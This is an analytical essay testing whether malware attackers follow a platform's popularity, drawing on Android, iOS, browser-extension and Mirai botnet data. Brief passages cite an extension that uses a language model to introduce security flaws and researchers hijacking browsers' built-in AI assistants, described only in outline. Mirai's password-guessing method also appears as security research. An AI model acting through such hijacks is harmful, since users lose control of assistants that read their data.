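In June 2012, Andrew Sullivan argued on a mailing list for network operators that Windows had the most malware because almost everyone used it. He said phones and tablets would soon outnumber laptops and desktops, which would test whether attackers follow users. If popularity mattered most, criminals would then attack Android and iOS "in about equal proportions", perhaps after a delay while they built new tools. If the security of the target mattered more, they might not attack both equally. Owen DeLong (2012), in *Re: vulnerability and popularity*, replied that attackers choose the softest targets that are numerous enough to give them what they want.

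DeLong was closer. Kaspersky reported in 2013 that 99% of mobile threats targeted Android, according to the CERN bulletin *Android is the new Windows*. Android had more users than iOS, but not enough to explain this. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) puts Android's share of mobile devices at 75%. If iOS accounted for all the remaining devices and threats, Android would have three times as many users and 99 times as many threats. With the same k for both systems, b would have to be ln 99 / ln 3, or about 4.2.

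The two systems did not have the same k. CERN noted that nobody controlled the Android app market as a whole, whereas Apple ran a single central store. Android phones were also slow to get updates. Only 10% of them ran the newest version of Android, while 60% of Apple's devices had moved to iOS 6 within a month of its release.

The balance looks much the same today. Of the 20 malicious programs that Kaspersky's mobile customers encountered most often in 2025, 18 were for Android, one was for Linux and one had a label covering several systems (*Mobile malware evolution in 2025*). None was specific to iOS.

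### What security companies can see on an iPhone

Part of this gap comes from what security companies can measure. An antivirus app on Android can check the other apps on the phone, and companies count attacks by adding up the results. iOS stops apps from inspecting one another, so no company can make the same count on iPhones. Even if criminals had released equal numbers of malicious apps for both systems, the published totals would have shown Android far ahead.

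Criminal marketplaces provide evidence that doesn't depend on antivirus products. Interpol looked through them for Kaspersky's *Mobile malware evolution 2016* and found sellers charging up to $2,500 a month for Android malware that gathered victims' financial details. The only product it named that worked on iPhones was Galileo, a surveillance system from the Italian company Hacking Team, which also worked on Android and other platforms. The gap between Android and iPhones in ordinary crime is therefore probably real, although nobody knows whether it is as wide as 99 to 1.

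Apple's review lets some malicious apps through. Kaspersky's *Mobile malware evolution in 2024* describes SparkCat, hidden code that searched people's photos for the recovery phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets. Apps on both Google Play and Apple's App Store contained it. The code had been spreading since at least March 2024, and the stores removed the apps only in February 2025. *The Rise of Mobile Malware*, from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, also reports adware that got past both stores' checks.

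iPhone owners also face spyware aimed at particular people. ANSSI's *Threat landscape about mobile devices* (2025) reports that the agency, which handles cybersecurity for the French government, had dealt with several phones compromised by such spyware in three years. Products of this kind, such as Pegasus, can take over an iPhone through a flaw in its software, without the owner installing anything, so app review doesn't stop them. In the profit formula, N may be a few dozen people, while v, the value of one person's messages to a government, is enormous. The popularity of iPhones hardly matters to such a buyer, who attacks whatever phone the target carries. A count of attacks gives one of these infections the same weight as one unwanted advertising app, so low totals for iOS say little about how much harm the worst attacks do.

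### Android's record year by year

Looking at Android over time avoids comparing two companies' systems. The table shows the number of Android devices beside three measures of abuse. Google measures harm by the share of devices on which a routine scan finds a "potentially harmful application", its term for trojans, spyware, phishing apps and the like. Kaspersky counts the attacks its mobile products block, including adware. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

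| Year | Active Android devices | Devices with a harmful app | Apps blocked from Google Play | Attacks Kaspersky blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | – | under 1% | – | – |
| 2016 | – | – | – | nearly 40 million |
| 2017 | – | 0.56% | – | 66.4 million |
| 2018 | over 2 billion | 0.45% | – | 116.5 million |
| 2020 | over 2.5 billion | – | – | 63 million |
| 2021 | – | – | – | 46.2 million |
| 2022 | – | – | – | 22.3 million |
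| 2023 | – | – | 2.28 million | 33.8 million |
| 2024 | – | – | 2.36 million | 33.3 million |
| 2025 | over 2.8 billion | – | 1.75 million | 14.1 million |

The 2014 rate comes from Google (2018), which reports a steady decline since then. The 2017 and 2018 rates come from Google's *Android Security & Privacy 2018 Year In Review* (2019). The series can't be extended past 2018 because Google's *Android ecosystem security*, which starts in 2019, counts only harmful apps from Google Play. The 2025 device figure is a minimum because it counts only devices covered by one of Google's fraud protections, in 185 markets.

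Between 2017 and 2018, attacks on mobile devices rose while harm fell. Kaspersky's *Mobile malware evolution 2018* reports that attacks doubled, though its totals show an increase of 75%. The share of Android devices with a harmful app fell by a fifth, so fewer devices had one unless the number of Android devices grew by more than 24%. The number of Kaspersky customers attacked rose by only 8%, to 9.9 million, so each faced about 12 attacks instead of seven. The attacks were apparently less successful.

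Google's improvement is hard to measure exactly because the company changed its definitions in 2018. It began counting click fraud, in which an app secretly clicks on advertisements, and this raised the rate. It also stopped counting harmful apps that users installed despite a warning, which lowered the rate. Google attributes much of that year's rise in the United States, from 0.4% to 0.5%, to the addition of click fraud.

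Kaspersky's count fell sharply after 2018 while Android kept growing. Using device figures of 2 billion for 2018 and 2.5 billion for 2020, b for those two years is ln(63/116.5) / ln(2.5/2) = −0.61/0.22, or about −2.8. Growth from 2020 to 2025 was a little over 2% a year, but the 2025 figure is a minimum, so the next two rows assume 3%.

| Period | Devices | Attacks | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2020 | × 1.25 | × 0.54 | −2.8 |
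| 2022 to 2023 | × 1.03 | × 1.52 | 14 |
| 2023 to 2024 | × 1.03 | × 0.98 | −0.5 |

As with Kaspersky's counts of web-based attacks, none of these can be a real response to user numbers. When the install base changes by only a few per cent a year, any change in k has a much larger effect.

Some of the swings came from individual criminal groups. Attacks by banking Trojans, which steal from people's bank accounts, began to climb in May 2018 and peaked that September, too short a time for the number of phones to have changed much. Kaspersky blamed two families. One of them, Asacub, reached 62.5% of all the customers who encountered a banking Trojan that year, and spread by texting itself to everyone in the victim's phone book. Kaspersky's *2021 Mobile threats report* (2022) partly attributes the high total for 2020 to a wave of attacks at the start of the pandemic lockdowns, and describes criminals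 moving towards more profitable attacks as the total fell. That shift continued in 2024, when banking Trojan attacks rose by 196% while total attacks barely changed (Kaspersky, 2025).

Other swings came from changes in how Kaspersky counted attacks. The table's 2022 figure is a restated one from Kaspersky's *Attacks on mobile devices significantly increase in 2023* (2024), so the apparent halving since 2021 may be largely due to the revision. The drop to 14.1 million in 2025 is almost certainly due in large part to a new method that Kaspersky adopted in the third quarter. Before that change, Kaspersky's *Attacks on smartphones increased in the first half of 2025* (2025) put attacks in those six months 29% above the first half of 2024 and 48% above the second half. If the two halves of 2024 add up to 33.3 million, they were about 17.8 million and 15.5 million, and the first half of 2025 must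 have seen about 23 million. That is more than the total Kaspersky later published for all of 2025 using the new method. Under that method, banking Trojan attacks also seem to have risen about 1.5 times in 2024, rather than nearly tripling.

The number of apps that Google blocks is also a weak guide to attacks, because it includes every app that broke a policy, even those from honest developers who made a mistake. The number fell by 26% in 2025. BusinessGhana's *Google says its AI systems helped deter Play Store malware in 2025* reports Google's explanation that fewer criminals are trying because its defences have improved. That may be right, but Google also expanded the checks that warn developers of common mistakes before they submit an app. Those checks would lower the total even if criminals submitted as many apps as before.

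### Phones that stay inside Google Play

Android allows sideloading, which means installing apps from outside the official store, while Apple has mostly refused to. This makes it possible to compare strict and loose rules on one operating system. In its review of 2018, Google separated devices that had installed apps only from Google Play from devices that had also installed apps from elsewhere.

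| Year | Harmful app present, Google Play only | Harmful app present, other sources too | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.05% | 0.74% | 15 |
| 2017 | 0.08% | 0.80% | 10 |
| 2018 | 0.08% | 0.68% | 8.5 |

In 2018, 0.45% of Android devices had a harmful app. The rate was 0.08% for devices that used only Google Play and 0.68% for devices that also used other sources. If x is the share of devices in the second group, then 0.68x + 0.08(1 − x) = 0.45, and x is about 62%. This group probably includes many phones that got apps from their maker's own store. With two billion devices, about nine million had a harmful app. If every device had matched the rate for Google Play alone, the number would have been 1.6 million.

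That calculation gives an upper limit on what a strict rule could have achieved, because some people who sideload are looking for pirated apps and would take risks under any rules. Differences between countries explain little of the ratio, however. In each of the five largest Android markets (India, the United States, Brazil, Indonesia and Russia), devices that used other sources were seven to 11 times as likely to have a harmful app as devices that didn't.

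Between 2017 and 2018, installs from Google Play grew by 16%, but the share of installs that were harmful fell by 31%. The number of harmful installs therefore fell by about a fifth (1.16 × 0.69 ≈ 0.80). The harmful-install figures exclude click fraud, which Google hadn't counted before.

Google both reviews the store's apps and decides which apps count as harmful, so an app that fooled its reviewers may fool its scanner too. That would make Google Play look safer than it is in all of Google's comparisons. The rate also describes only the moment of the scan. Google reports stopping 1.6 billion attempts to install harmful apps from outside the store in 2018, 73% of the total, so roughly 600 million succeeded. Even allowing for repeated installs on the same phone, far more than nine million people must have encountered a harmful app during the year.

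### How unwanted apps reach phones

Kotzias and colleagues measured the same thing without relying on Google's judgement. They used records from 12 million Android devices that ran one large company's antivirus software between June and September 2019. The records listed the apps on each device and usually the program that installed each one. The researchers looked up 4.6 million of the 34.6 million different app files on VirusTotal, the shared scanning service, and called a file unwanted if at least four antivirus engines flagged it. Unwanted files include adware as well as malware.

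Over the four months, 18.3% of the devices had at least one unwanted app, and 11.2% had malware. The first figure ranged from 10% to 24% under stricter and looser thresholds. These are lower bounds, because the researchers treated every file they hadn't looked up as harmless. The 18.3% is about 40 times Google's 0.45% for the year before, mainly because Google used a narrower definition and recorded what was on the phone at the time of a scan.

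Kotzias and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 15% of the computers at one large company had an antivirus detection in four months of 2014. They conclude that Android phones are no better protected than Windows machines in this respect, despite having an official store. The comparison is loose, since company computers have professional administrators and the Windows study relied on a single antivirus product, but it counts against the idea that a store with rules solves the problem.

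The researchers could identify which program installed the app in 413 million installs. The last column below shows the risk of each route, which is its share of unwanted installs divided by its share of all installs, scaled so that Google Play equals 1.

| Route | All installs | Unwanted installs | Unwanted share of distinct files | Risk per install |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% | 1 |
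| Alternative stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% | 2.4 |
| Restored backups | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% | 3.1 |
| Manual installs | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% | 19 |
| Software from the phone's maker or network | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% | 19 |
| Web browsers | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.8% | – |

The paper describes alternative stores as five times riskier than Google Play, but that figure counts each distinct file once, regardless of how many people installed it. By number of installs, alternative stores were 2.4 times as risky. All sources outside Google Play combined were 3.3 times as risky, much less than the 23-fold gap in Google's own install figures for 2018 (0.92% against 0.04%). The researchers' wider definition includes adware, which Google Play's review seems to stop less often than malware. Browsers may also matter more than the table suggests, because people often install files from the web by hand,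 and the records don't show where hand-installed files came from.

Google Play has the lowest risk per install of the large routes, but it is the source of two-thirds of unwanted installs. The numbers view easily explains the large share of unwanted installs, but it explains the lower risk per install less easily. Treating all the alternative stores as one rival gives b = ln(67.5/10.4) / ln(87.2/5.7) ≈ 0.69. Splitting their installs evenly among about 100 stores gives 0.88. Both estimates assume that every store has the same k, but Google's review is almost certainly stricter than most, so Google Play could have a smaller k and b could be 1 or higher.

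Stores of similar size allow a fairer test. The stores of the Chinese phone makers Vivo and Huawei each supplied about 9,000 different apps to phones in the sample, but 0.9% of the files from Vivo's store were unwanted, compared with 11.7% of those from Huawei's. Amazon's store supplied about 23,000 apps and had an unwanted rate of 0.7%, while the Iranian store Bazaar supplied about 20,000 and had a rate of 10.5%. The number of apps is a rough substitute for the number of users, and antivirus engines sometimes flag harmless apps because of the tools developers use to protect their code. Still, these 13-fold and 15-fold differences are hard to explain without the stores' rules or their customers' habits.

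### Ways round the store

The software that phone makers and mobile networks put on their devices accounted for 0.4% of installs but 6% of unwanted ones. Kotzias and colleagues suspect that advertisers pay for many of these installs. Some of the software has system privileges, so the owner can't remove it. Criminals have also used this route to spread outright malware. Google's review of 2018 explains that an attacker who gets a harmful app onto phones before they are sold has to deceive only a manufacturer or one of its suppliers, instead of persuading users one at a time to install it from a store. Even an unpopular phone model can give the attacker hundreds of thousands of victims. Chamois, a malware family spread partly in this way, had more than 199 million installs. Google responded by scanning manufacturers' software before approving it, and stopped 242 versions in the first year.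 Kaspersky still found a new backdoor of this type, Keenadu, at the end of 2025.

Attackers have also got malware into the official store inside other people's apps. Necro, the most widespread malware that Kotzias and colleagues found, was on 680,000 of the devices. One app that had carried it was CamScanner, a popular document scanner on Google Play, whose developers blamed another company's advertising component. A criminal who gets code into such a component can reach the users of many apps without building an audience for any of them.

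The profit formula predicts detours like these when review raises the cost of attacking through the store. Review can still be worthwhile, because the detours have costs too and owners can close some of them. In 2025 Google blocked 266 million attempts to install risky apps that came from browsers, messaging apps and similar sources and requested permissions often used in financial fraud. Google also plans to extend the identity checks it makes on Google Play developers to the rest of Android, and said it would open them to all developers in 2026. If abuse outside the store falls as the checks spread, while the number of phones stays about the same, that will be better evidence for gatekeeping than any comparison between people who sideload and people who don't.

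### Country, income and old software

Android is common in poorer countries, where many people buy cheap phones, so its higher totals might partly reflect where its users live. Kaspersky's country figures show that different crimes concentrate in different places. In 2016 its customers were most likely to encounter any mobile malware in Bangladesh (50%), Iran (47%) and Nepal (43%), while mobile ransomware was most common in Germany (2.5%), the United States (2.4%) and Canada (2.3%). The leading ransomware family demanded $100 to $200 to unlock a phone, which more people can afford in Germany than in Bangladesh. It also checked the phone's language and left users in Russia and some neighbouring countries alone.

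Kaspersky's 2021 figures show a similar split. Iran, China and Saudi Arabia had the highest share of users who met any mobile malware, while Japan, Spain and Turkey had the highest share who met banking Trojans. Adware earns a tiny amount per click, so it needs as many phones as possible, however poor their owners. Theft pays better where bank balances are larger. Income is only part of the explanation, since Saudi Arabia is a rich country on the first list, and each year's ranking also depends on where a few gangs operate.

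Income doesn't explain why criminals attack iPhones less than Android phones. iPhones cost more than most Android phones, so their owners are on average better off and should be more attractive targets. Differences between countries could explain some of the gap, because worldwide Android totals include a lot of adware in places where few people own iPhones. But Android was also heavily attacked in rich countries early on. According to CERN, the security company Sophos reported in 2013 that Android devices in Australia and the United States had faced more malware attacks than PCs over three months. A proper test would compare the two systems within one country, but nobody has been able to do that because security companies can see only a limited amount of what happens on iPhones.

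A country's number of Android devices is a poor predictor of their risk. In India, the largest market in 2018, 0.65% of devices had a harmful app. The rate was 0.5% in the United States, the second largest, and 0.23% in Brazil, the third. Indonesia, the fourth largest, had the highest rate among the five largest markets.

Old software is a more promising explanation. In 2018, Google found harmful apps on 0.65% of devices running Android 5, released in 2014, but on only 0.18% of those running the new Android 9. Google credits improvements that stop malware from taking control of the system and resisting removal. WordPress showed the opposite pattern, with criminals hacking up-to-date sites more often. But the gap between Android versions could also have other causes. Older phones had been in use longer, which gave them more time to pick up harmful apps. Android 9 was only a few months old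 and had few users, so attackers who follow users would have ignored it regardless of its security.

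## Browser extensions

A phone app can normally read only its own data, but a browser extension works inside the pages its user visits, which may include their email and bank account. An attacker can also take over a trusted extension and reach most of its users within days. So N in the profit formula could be the number of people who use the browser or the number who use one extension. If the number who use the extension matters more, the size of a platform will poorly predict the attacks on it.

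### What an extension can read and change

Every extension includes a manifest, a file that lists the permissions it needs. Some permissions cover browser functions, such as cookies, downloads or browsing history. Others name the websites where the extension may work, which can include every site. The browser summarises these requests for the user at installation. After that, one part of the extension runs inside each permitted page, where it can read or alter the contents. Another part runs in the background and can send what the first part finds to a server.

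Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher (2025), in *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions*, tested Supersonic AI, which offers to summarise emails and draft replies. When a tester opened an email containing a LinkedIn verification code, the extension sent the code to its maker's server, although the tester had not clicked on any of its features. This doesn't prove bad intent, because an extension that summarises email has to send the text somewhere. The researchers, who work at the security company Palo Alto Networks, judged the extension malicious partly because they didn't trust the server.

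Heule (2015) reported that over 71% of the 500 most popular Chrome extensions could easily leak a user's data from any site. Anyone who takes over such an extension inherits the broad permissions its users have already granted. Attacks can also work with narrow permissions. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) describes an extension that is designed to introduce security flaws through a language model and needs access only to the clipboard, the ChatGPT page and the attacker's server.

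Browsers update extensions automatically and ask the user for approval only if the new version needs extra permissions. In July 2026, Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader, which had over 1.6 million downloads, from their extension stores after researchers examined version 7.0.18. According to SC Media's *Malicious ModHeader extension pulled from Chrome and Edge stores* (2026), that version contained hidden code for recording the web domains people visited and sending them to a server each day. The recording was off by default, but the code, the encryption key and the upload schedule were in place. The removal didn't delete installed copies.

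Google's newer rules for extensions, called Manifest V3, forbid them to fetch and run code from elsewhere, so that reviewers can see everything that will run. But *It's not Easy* (Rosenzweig, Dalla Valle and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 76.8% of extensions in the Chrome Web Store had switched by September 2025. Reviewers also have to spot the harmful change in an update. Seetharam and colleagues compared versions of a fake assistant for the chatbot DeepSeek and found the first two clean. The update that added the attacker's server also rescrambled an 8,000-line file, which hid the important change among thousands of meaningless ones. *You've Changed* (Pantelaios, Nikiforakis and Kapravelos, 2020) reports 143 malicious extensions found by comparing successive versions.

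### Publishing, buying and hijacking

An attacker can publish an extension and wait for it to become popular. A group that the security company Koi calls ShadyPanda began uploading extensions to the Chrome and Edge stores in 2018. Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* reports that five of them, including Clean Master, had 300,000 users and worked normally until an update in mid-2024 made them download new code every hour. Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025) reports that another five, on Edge, spied on 4 million people, and that one of these, WeTab, had 3 million downloads. Malpedia, a malware encyclopedia run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, lists a second Koi report, dated 30 December 2025, that put the group's total at 8.8 million infected browsers.

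An attacker can also reach an extension's users by buying the extension, as criminals did with WordPress plugins. The Great Suspender, which put idle tabs to sleep to save memory, had about two million users when its developer sold it in 2020. The buyer then added malicious code in an update. *Hulk* (2014), a study of 48,000 Chrome extensions, had already mentioned reports of criminals buying extensions to reach their users.

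Whether buying an extension is profitable may depend little on its number of users and mainly on how long it stays in the store. Suppose sellers charge five cents per user and each user earns the buyer two cents a month from redirected searches (both figures are invented). The buyer recovers the price in two and a half months whether the extension has 10,000 users or ten million. If Google removes it after a month, the buyer loses money at either size.

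The third route is to hijack a developer's account. Cyberhaven sells software, including a Chrome extension, that stops employees from leaking company data. On 24 December 2024, a phishing attack gave someone access to an employee's Chrome Web Store account. DomainTools' *Cyberhaven Breach Likely Part of a Long-Term Criminal Campaign* (2025) explains that the email led the employee to authorise a malicious third-party application. The attacker then published a malicious version of the extension. Cyberhaven noticed at 11:54 p.m. UTC on 25 December and removed it within an hour.

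The same attackers had hit other developers, and investigators kept finding more compromised extensions. On 27 December, SiliconANGLE's *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users* (2024) reported several. According to a UAE Cyber Security Council notice shared by Abu Dhabi's financial centre, ADGM (2025), the count rose from 16 extensions with over 600,000 users to at least 36 with about 2.6 million.

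The 36 hijacked extensions averaged about 72,000 users, which is large for an extension, but the most popular ones have over ten million. Attackers ought to aim for the largest, since hijacking an extension with a million users takes about as much work as hijacking one with a thousand. But phishing is a scalable attack in Herley's sense, so these attackers may have written to many developers and used whichever accounts they got.

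Attackers whose malware is already on a computer don't need a popular extension, so only the number of people using the browser matters to them. Cubbins (2026), in *Sneaky malware can force rogue extensions onto Chrome and Edge*, reports an operation that installs extensions without the user's consent and steals passwords and banking details.

### What got into the Chrome Web Store

Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues (2015), in *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions*, describe WebEval, a system Google used to find malicious extensions. Over three years they detected 9,523, nearly 10% of all submissions. They put WebEval's detection rate at 96.5%, and they removed half of the malware within 25 minutes of its creation. Fewer than 100 extensions escaped immediate detection, but these infected over 50 million users, so about 1% of the malicious extensions probably did most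 of the damage.

Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, studied problem extensions that got into the store. They used records from ChromeStats, which has archived the store's extensions since July 2020, including those Google later deleted. Between then and May 2023, Google removed 10,426 extensions for containing malware and 15,404 for breaking other rules. The study compared these extensions, along with 184 that had known security flaws, with 226,762 that had no known problem.

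The malicious extensions stayed in the store for an average of 380 days after their last update. Some may have been malicious before that update, so the true average could be longer. One, TeleApp, lasted 3,105 days. Together the malicious extensions had 280 million users when Google removed them, and the other two groups brought the total to 346 million. Both figures count a person with several such extensions once for each one installed.

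The average stay of 380 days is for malware that survived the early checks. Google removed half the malware within 25 minutes, but ChromeStats visits the store only once a day, so it would usually have no record of an extension removed that quickly. For the same reason, comparing Google's count of 9,523 with the later count of 10,426 doesn't show how fast malicious extensions multiplied.

A few developers also published many of the malicious extensions. One, newtabexperience.com, published 1,041, or a tenth of them, and 30 developers had more than 100 each. Many were copies of one program with different wallpaper. Moreno and Vallina-Rodriguez (2024), in *Did I Vet You Before?*, found that 86% of the extensions that broke the store's rules closely resembled ones it had already vetted. Hsu and colleagues found nine screenshot extensions with identical background code. Google removed three of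 them for breaking its rules, each on a different date between January and March 2023, although none had changed in the meantime. Starting again after a removal probably took these developers almost no work, which weakens removal as a deterrent.

Automatic detection works less well than laboratory tests suggest. Rosenzweig and colleagues trained three programs on 7,140 extensions that Google had flagged as malicious and 63,598 that were probably harmless, and the programs were about 98% accurate. The programs then flagged more than 1,000 of 35,462 extensions that developers had published or updated in 2023. The researchers checked about a fifth of the flagged extensions by hand and could confirm only 68 as malicious. They attribute the drop in accuracy to extensions changing over time. The 68 had passed Google's review and had more than 13 million users. If the unchecked ones were similar,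 the flagged extensions included about 340 malicious ones, or 1% of the sample.

Antivirus products detected only 1% of the extensions that the store had flagged as malware, according to Moreno and Vallina-Rodriguez. Counting malicious extensions by antivirus detections, the way phone and Mac malware is counted, would therefore miss nearly all of them.

### Popular extensions and malicious ones

Hsu and colleagues give the best available figures on whether attackers prefer popular extensions. The average malicious extension had 27,000 users, compared with 11,000 for those with no known problem. A quarter of the malicious ones had more than 5,000 users, compared with between 6% and 15% of all extensions in the store, so malicious extensions were 1.6 to 4.5 times as likely to be that popular. Malware made up 4% of the extensions but, multiplying the averages by the number of extensions, about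 10% of their users.

However, an attacker may have bought an extension because it was already popular, or advertised a malicious one until it became popular. The user counts are from the day of removal, so they don't show which happened. Google and outside researchers may also examine popular extensions more closely, which would leave more small malicious ones undiscovered.

The typical malicious extension was tiny. At least half had 140 users or fewer, so the average of 27,000 comes from a small number of very large ones. Groups of extensions that researchers exposed later also varied widely in size:

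| Group of malicious extensions | Number | Users or installs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by Google, 2020 to 2023 | 10,426 | 280 million | 27,000 |
| Found by Rosenzweig and colleagues | 68 | over 13 million | 190,000 |
| Hijacked around December 2024 | 36 | 2.6 million | 72,000 |
| ShadyPanda's two spying campaigns | 10 | 4.3 million | 430,000 |
| Cryptocurrency thieves, August 2026 | 19 | 80,000 | 4,200 |
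| Search hijackers, October 2026 | 319 | 13.4 million | 42,000 |

The last two come from investigations by the security company Socket. *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (Zanki, 2026) describes extensions that emptied cryptocurrency wallets and stole passwords. *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (TechSpot, 2026) gives the number affected. *Researchers Uncover 319 Chrome Extensions Hijacking Search Traffic* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the search hijackers sent people's searches through the operators' servers. *Over 300 Chrome extensions found hijacking searches of 13.4 million users* (Tom's Guide) adds that the searches ended up at Yahoo and Bing.

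As with adware and bank theft on phones, the difference in size may reflect how much attackers earn from each victim, since search hijackers need far more victims than wallet thieves do. Two groups are too few to establish this, and companies tend to publicise campaigns with large totals.

### Chrome, Edge and Firefox

Hsu and colleagues put Chrome's share of the desktop browser market at about 66%, which leaves about 34% for Edge, Firefox and all other browsers. If the number of malicious extensions is proportional to market share, Chrome should have at least twice as many as Edge.

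Whether attacks through extensions grow with a browser's user base depends on which campaign is counted. Cybersecurity Help's *ShadyPanda malware operation infects millions through browser extensions* reports that Koi linked ShadyPanda to 20 Chrome extensions and 125 Edge extensions. If attacks equal k times the number of users raised to the power b, with the same k for both browsers, b would be negative, so more users would mean fewer attacks. The cryptocurrency thieves had 18 extensions on Chrome and one on Edge, which puts b above 1 as long as Edge has at least 4% of the market.

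Google had removed ShadyPanda's malicious extensions from the Chrome store, but the operation was still active in Edge's store when Koi published its findings, and one extension there showed 3 million installs. Chrome and Edge extensions use largely the same code, so an attacker can offer one program in both stores with almost none of the work of switching platforms, which O'Donnell left out of his Mac forecast. The attacker will probably put most effort into the store that is slower to remove malware, even if it has fewer users.

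Market share is also the wrong measure of each store's audience, because Edge users can install extensions from the Chrome Web Store as well as from Microsoft's. Firefox is even harder to compare. All of the large studies above sampled the Chrome Web Store, and Seetharam and colleagues leave Edge and Firefox for future work. A fair comparison would require checking equal samples from the three stores with the same method and knowing how many people install extensions from each.

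### How many people have a malicious extension

By a rough estimate, about 6% of Chrome extension installations were malicious. Google removed malicious extensions with 280 million users over about 2.8 years, or roughly 100 million a year. If each extension stayed in the store for 380 days, about 100 million malicious installations were active at any given time, out of 1.6 billion in total. These figures count a person once for each extension they installed.

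The calculation assumes that user numbers stay constant and that large and small extensions last equally long. Both assumptions could be wrong, and Google may find the large extensions sooner. Chrome's store reports anything above ten million users as ten million, so 1.6 billion is too low and 6% is probably too high.

Turning this into a risk per person makes the problem worse. Seetharam and colleagues write that a typical user has 8 to 12 extensions. If 6% of installations were malicious and spread at random, someone with ten extensions would have almost an even chance of having a malicious one, which is hard to believe. Malicious extensions may be concentrated among a minority of people who install many of them, but checking this would require data on how many malicious installations belong to the same users. The number of Chrome users with at least one extension is also missing, so the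 compromise rate per user remains unknown.

### Fake AI assistants and stolen chats

Chatbots changed which browser extensions people install, so AI extensions are a test of how quickly attackers follow a new habit. Seetharam and colleagues report that web searches for "chrome extension ai" rose 900% in a year. Developers released 16 extensions for summarising text with AI in 2023 and 41 in the first part of 2025.

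Attackers copied new products quickly. A fake assistant for Manus, an AI agent launched in March 2025, was in the Chrome Web Store from that month until June. It belonged to the same campaign as the fake DeepSeek assistant, which passed questions to the real DeepSeek service and returned the answers while also contacting the attacker's server. The fake DeepSeek assistant had only about 350 installs, and Supersonic AI had 26 users.

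Another extension, Perplexity Search, imitated the AI search engine Perplexity and sent each question to the attacker's server. The server recorded the question and forwarded the browser to the real Perplexity site, so the user got a normal answer and had no reason to suspect anything. Criminals had long used this method to collect ordinary search terms, and adapting it to chatbots required little more than a new name and destination. Tom's Guide's *A fake Perplexity AI Chrome extension was secretly tracking browser searches* reported another case in July 2026.

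These cases show that attackers can respond to a new user habit within weeks, but they don't show that AI extensions are unusually dangerous. Seetharam and colleagues collected 5,551 extensions that appeared between 1 January and 15 September 2025 and mentioned AI in their name or description. They found 154 malicious ones (2.8%) that nobody had reported before. Malware made up about 4% of the extensions Hsu and colleagues studied. The two studies identified malware differently, and the 2.8% leaves out anything already reported, so malware could be either more or less common among AI extensions than among extensions overall. Still, honest developers seem to have responded to the demand for AI extensions about as fast as criminals did.

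The researchers list 30 AI-themed malicious extensions, although they give the total as 29 in the text. They found only 12 of these themselves. Ten others came from an investigation of the Cyberhaven compromise, including TinaMind, Bard AI chat and GPT 4 Summary with OpenAI. The December 2024 hijackers therefore seem to have taken over AI assistants that already had users. Hijacking probably reached far more people than the fake extensions did, although the hijackers may have taken over AI assistants because those developers fell for the phishing emails, not because of any special interest in AI.

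By July 2026, an extension that copied chats had a large audience of its own. Prompt Optimizer – SecondBrain promised to improve people's questions to chatbots and secretly collected their conversations on nine AI platforms, according to 24 Канал's *Шпион в браузере* (2026). It had about 100,000 users. That is nearly 300 times as many as the fake DeepSeek assistant had, and chatbot use did not grow nearly that much between the two reports. Most of the difference must come from how well each extension attracted users. (Attackers may soon want more than the chats. Cubbins (2026), in *How one extension hijacked 5 browsers’ built-in AI*, reports that researchers used a single extension to take control of the AI assistants built into Chrome, Edge and three other browsers.)

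## Connected home devices

Criminals who take over a router, a camera or a television box usually want its internet connection, not anything stored on it. They link thousands of these devices into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that one operator controls. They don't need to fool the owners, so they can keep adding devices until they have taken every one they can reach and break into. If botnets usually grow this way, attacks should level off even while sales of connected devices keep rising.

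### Building and selling a botnet

Mirai, the best-documented botnet of this kind, appeared in August 2016. Each infected device tried random internet addresses, looking for other devices that accepted a remote login. When it found one, it tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62, many of them factory settings that owners had never changed. If a pair worked, the infected device reported it to a server, and a separate program logged in and installed the malware. The newly infected device then started searching too. Mirai also shut down the device's login service and killed any rival malware it found.

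Owners are unlikely to notice an infection because the device keeps working, and most devices infected with Mirai sent less than 250 bytes a second while searching for others to infect. The floods are also short. Cloudflare (2026), which shields websites from denial-of-service attacks, reports that 91% of the attacks it blocked in the first half of the year ended within ten minutes. Restarting the device removes Mirai, but the old password still works, so the device is soon infected again.

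Even an owner who notices may be unable to fix the flaw. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* (2026) explains that manufacturers ship a device's software as one sealed package that only they can change, and stop updating old products. Censys, which scans the internet for exposed machines, still finds over 500,000 running Boa, a web server program its developers abandoned in 2005.

Botnet operators mainly sell floods for hire and residential proxies. Mirai's creators ran a company that offered to protect Minecraft servers from floods while secretly launching them. A residential proxy routes a customer's traffic through an ordinary household so that it seems to come from there. Customers use these proxies to commit advertising fraud, take over accounts and copy websites that block automated visitors. According to Nokia's *One year later* (2026), two weeks' use of one American home address can cost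 up to $95, compared with $0.30 for an Eastern European one.

### Mirai's first seven months

Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, tracked the outbreak from July 2016 to February 2017. They relied mainly on a "network telescope", a block of 4.7 million unused internet addresses, where most arriving traffic comes from random scanning. They could easily recognise Mirai's probes by an unusual feature. They also used scans of the whole internet to identify device models, decoy devices to collect copies of the malware, and a program that posed as an infected device and logged the operators' orders.

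The telescope received Mirai probes from 55.4 million addresses. But internet providers keep giving home devices new addresses, so the researchers counted the devices searching at the start of each hour and never found more than about 600,000. Counting every address would have overstated the botnet's size more than 90-fold.

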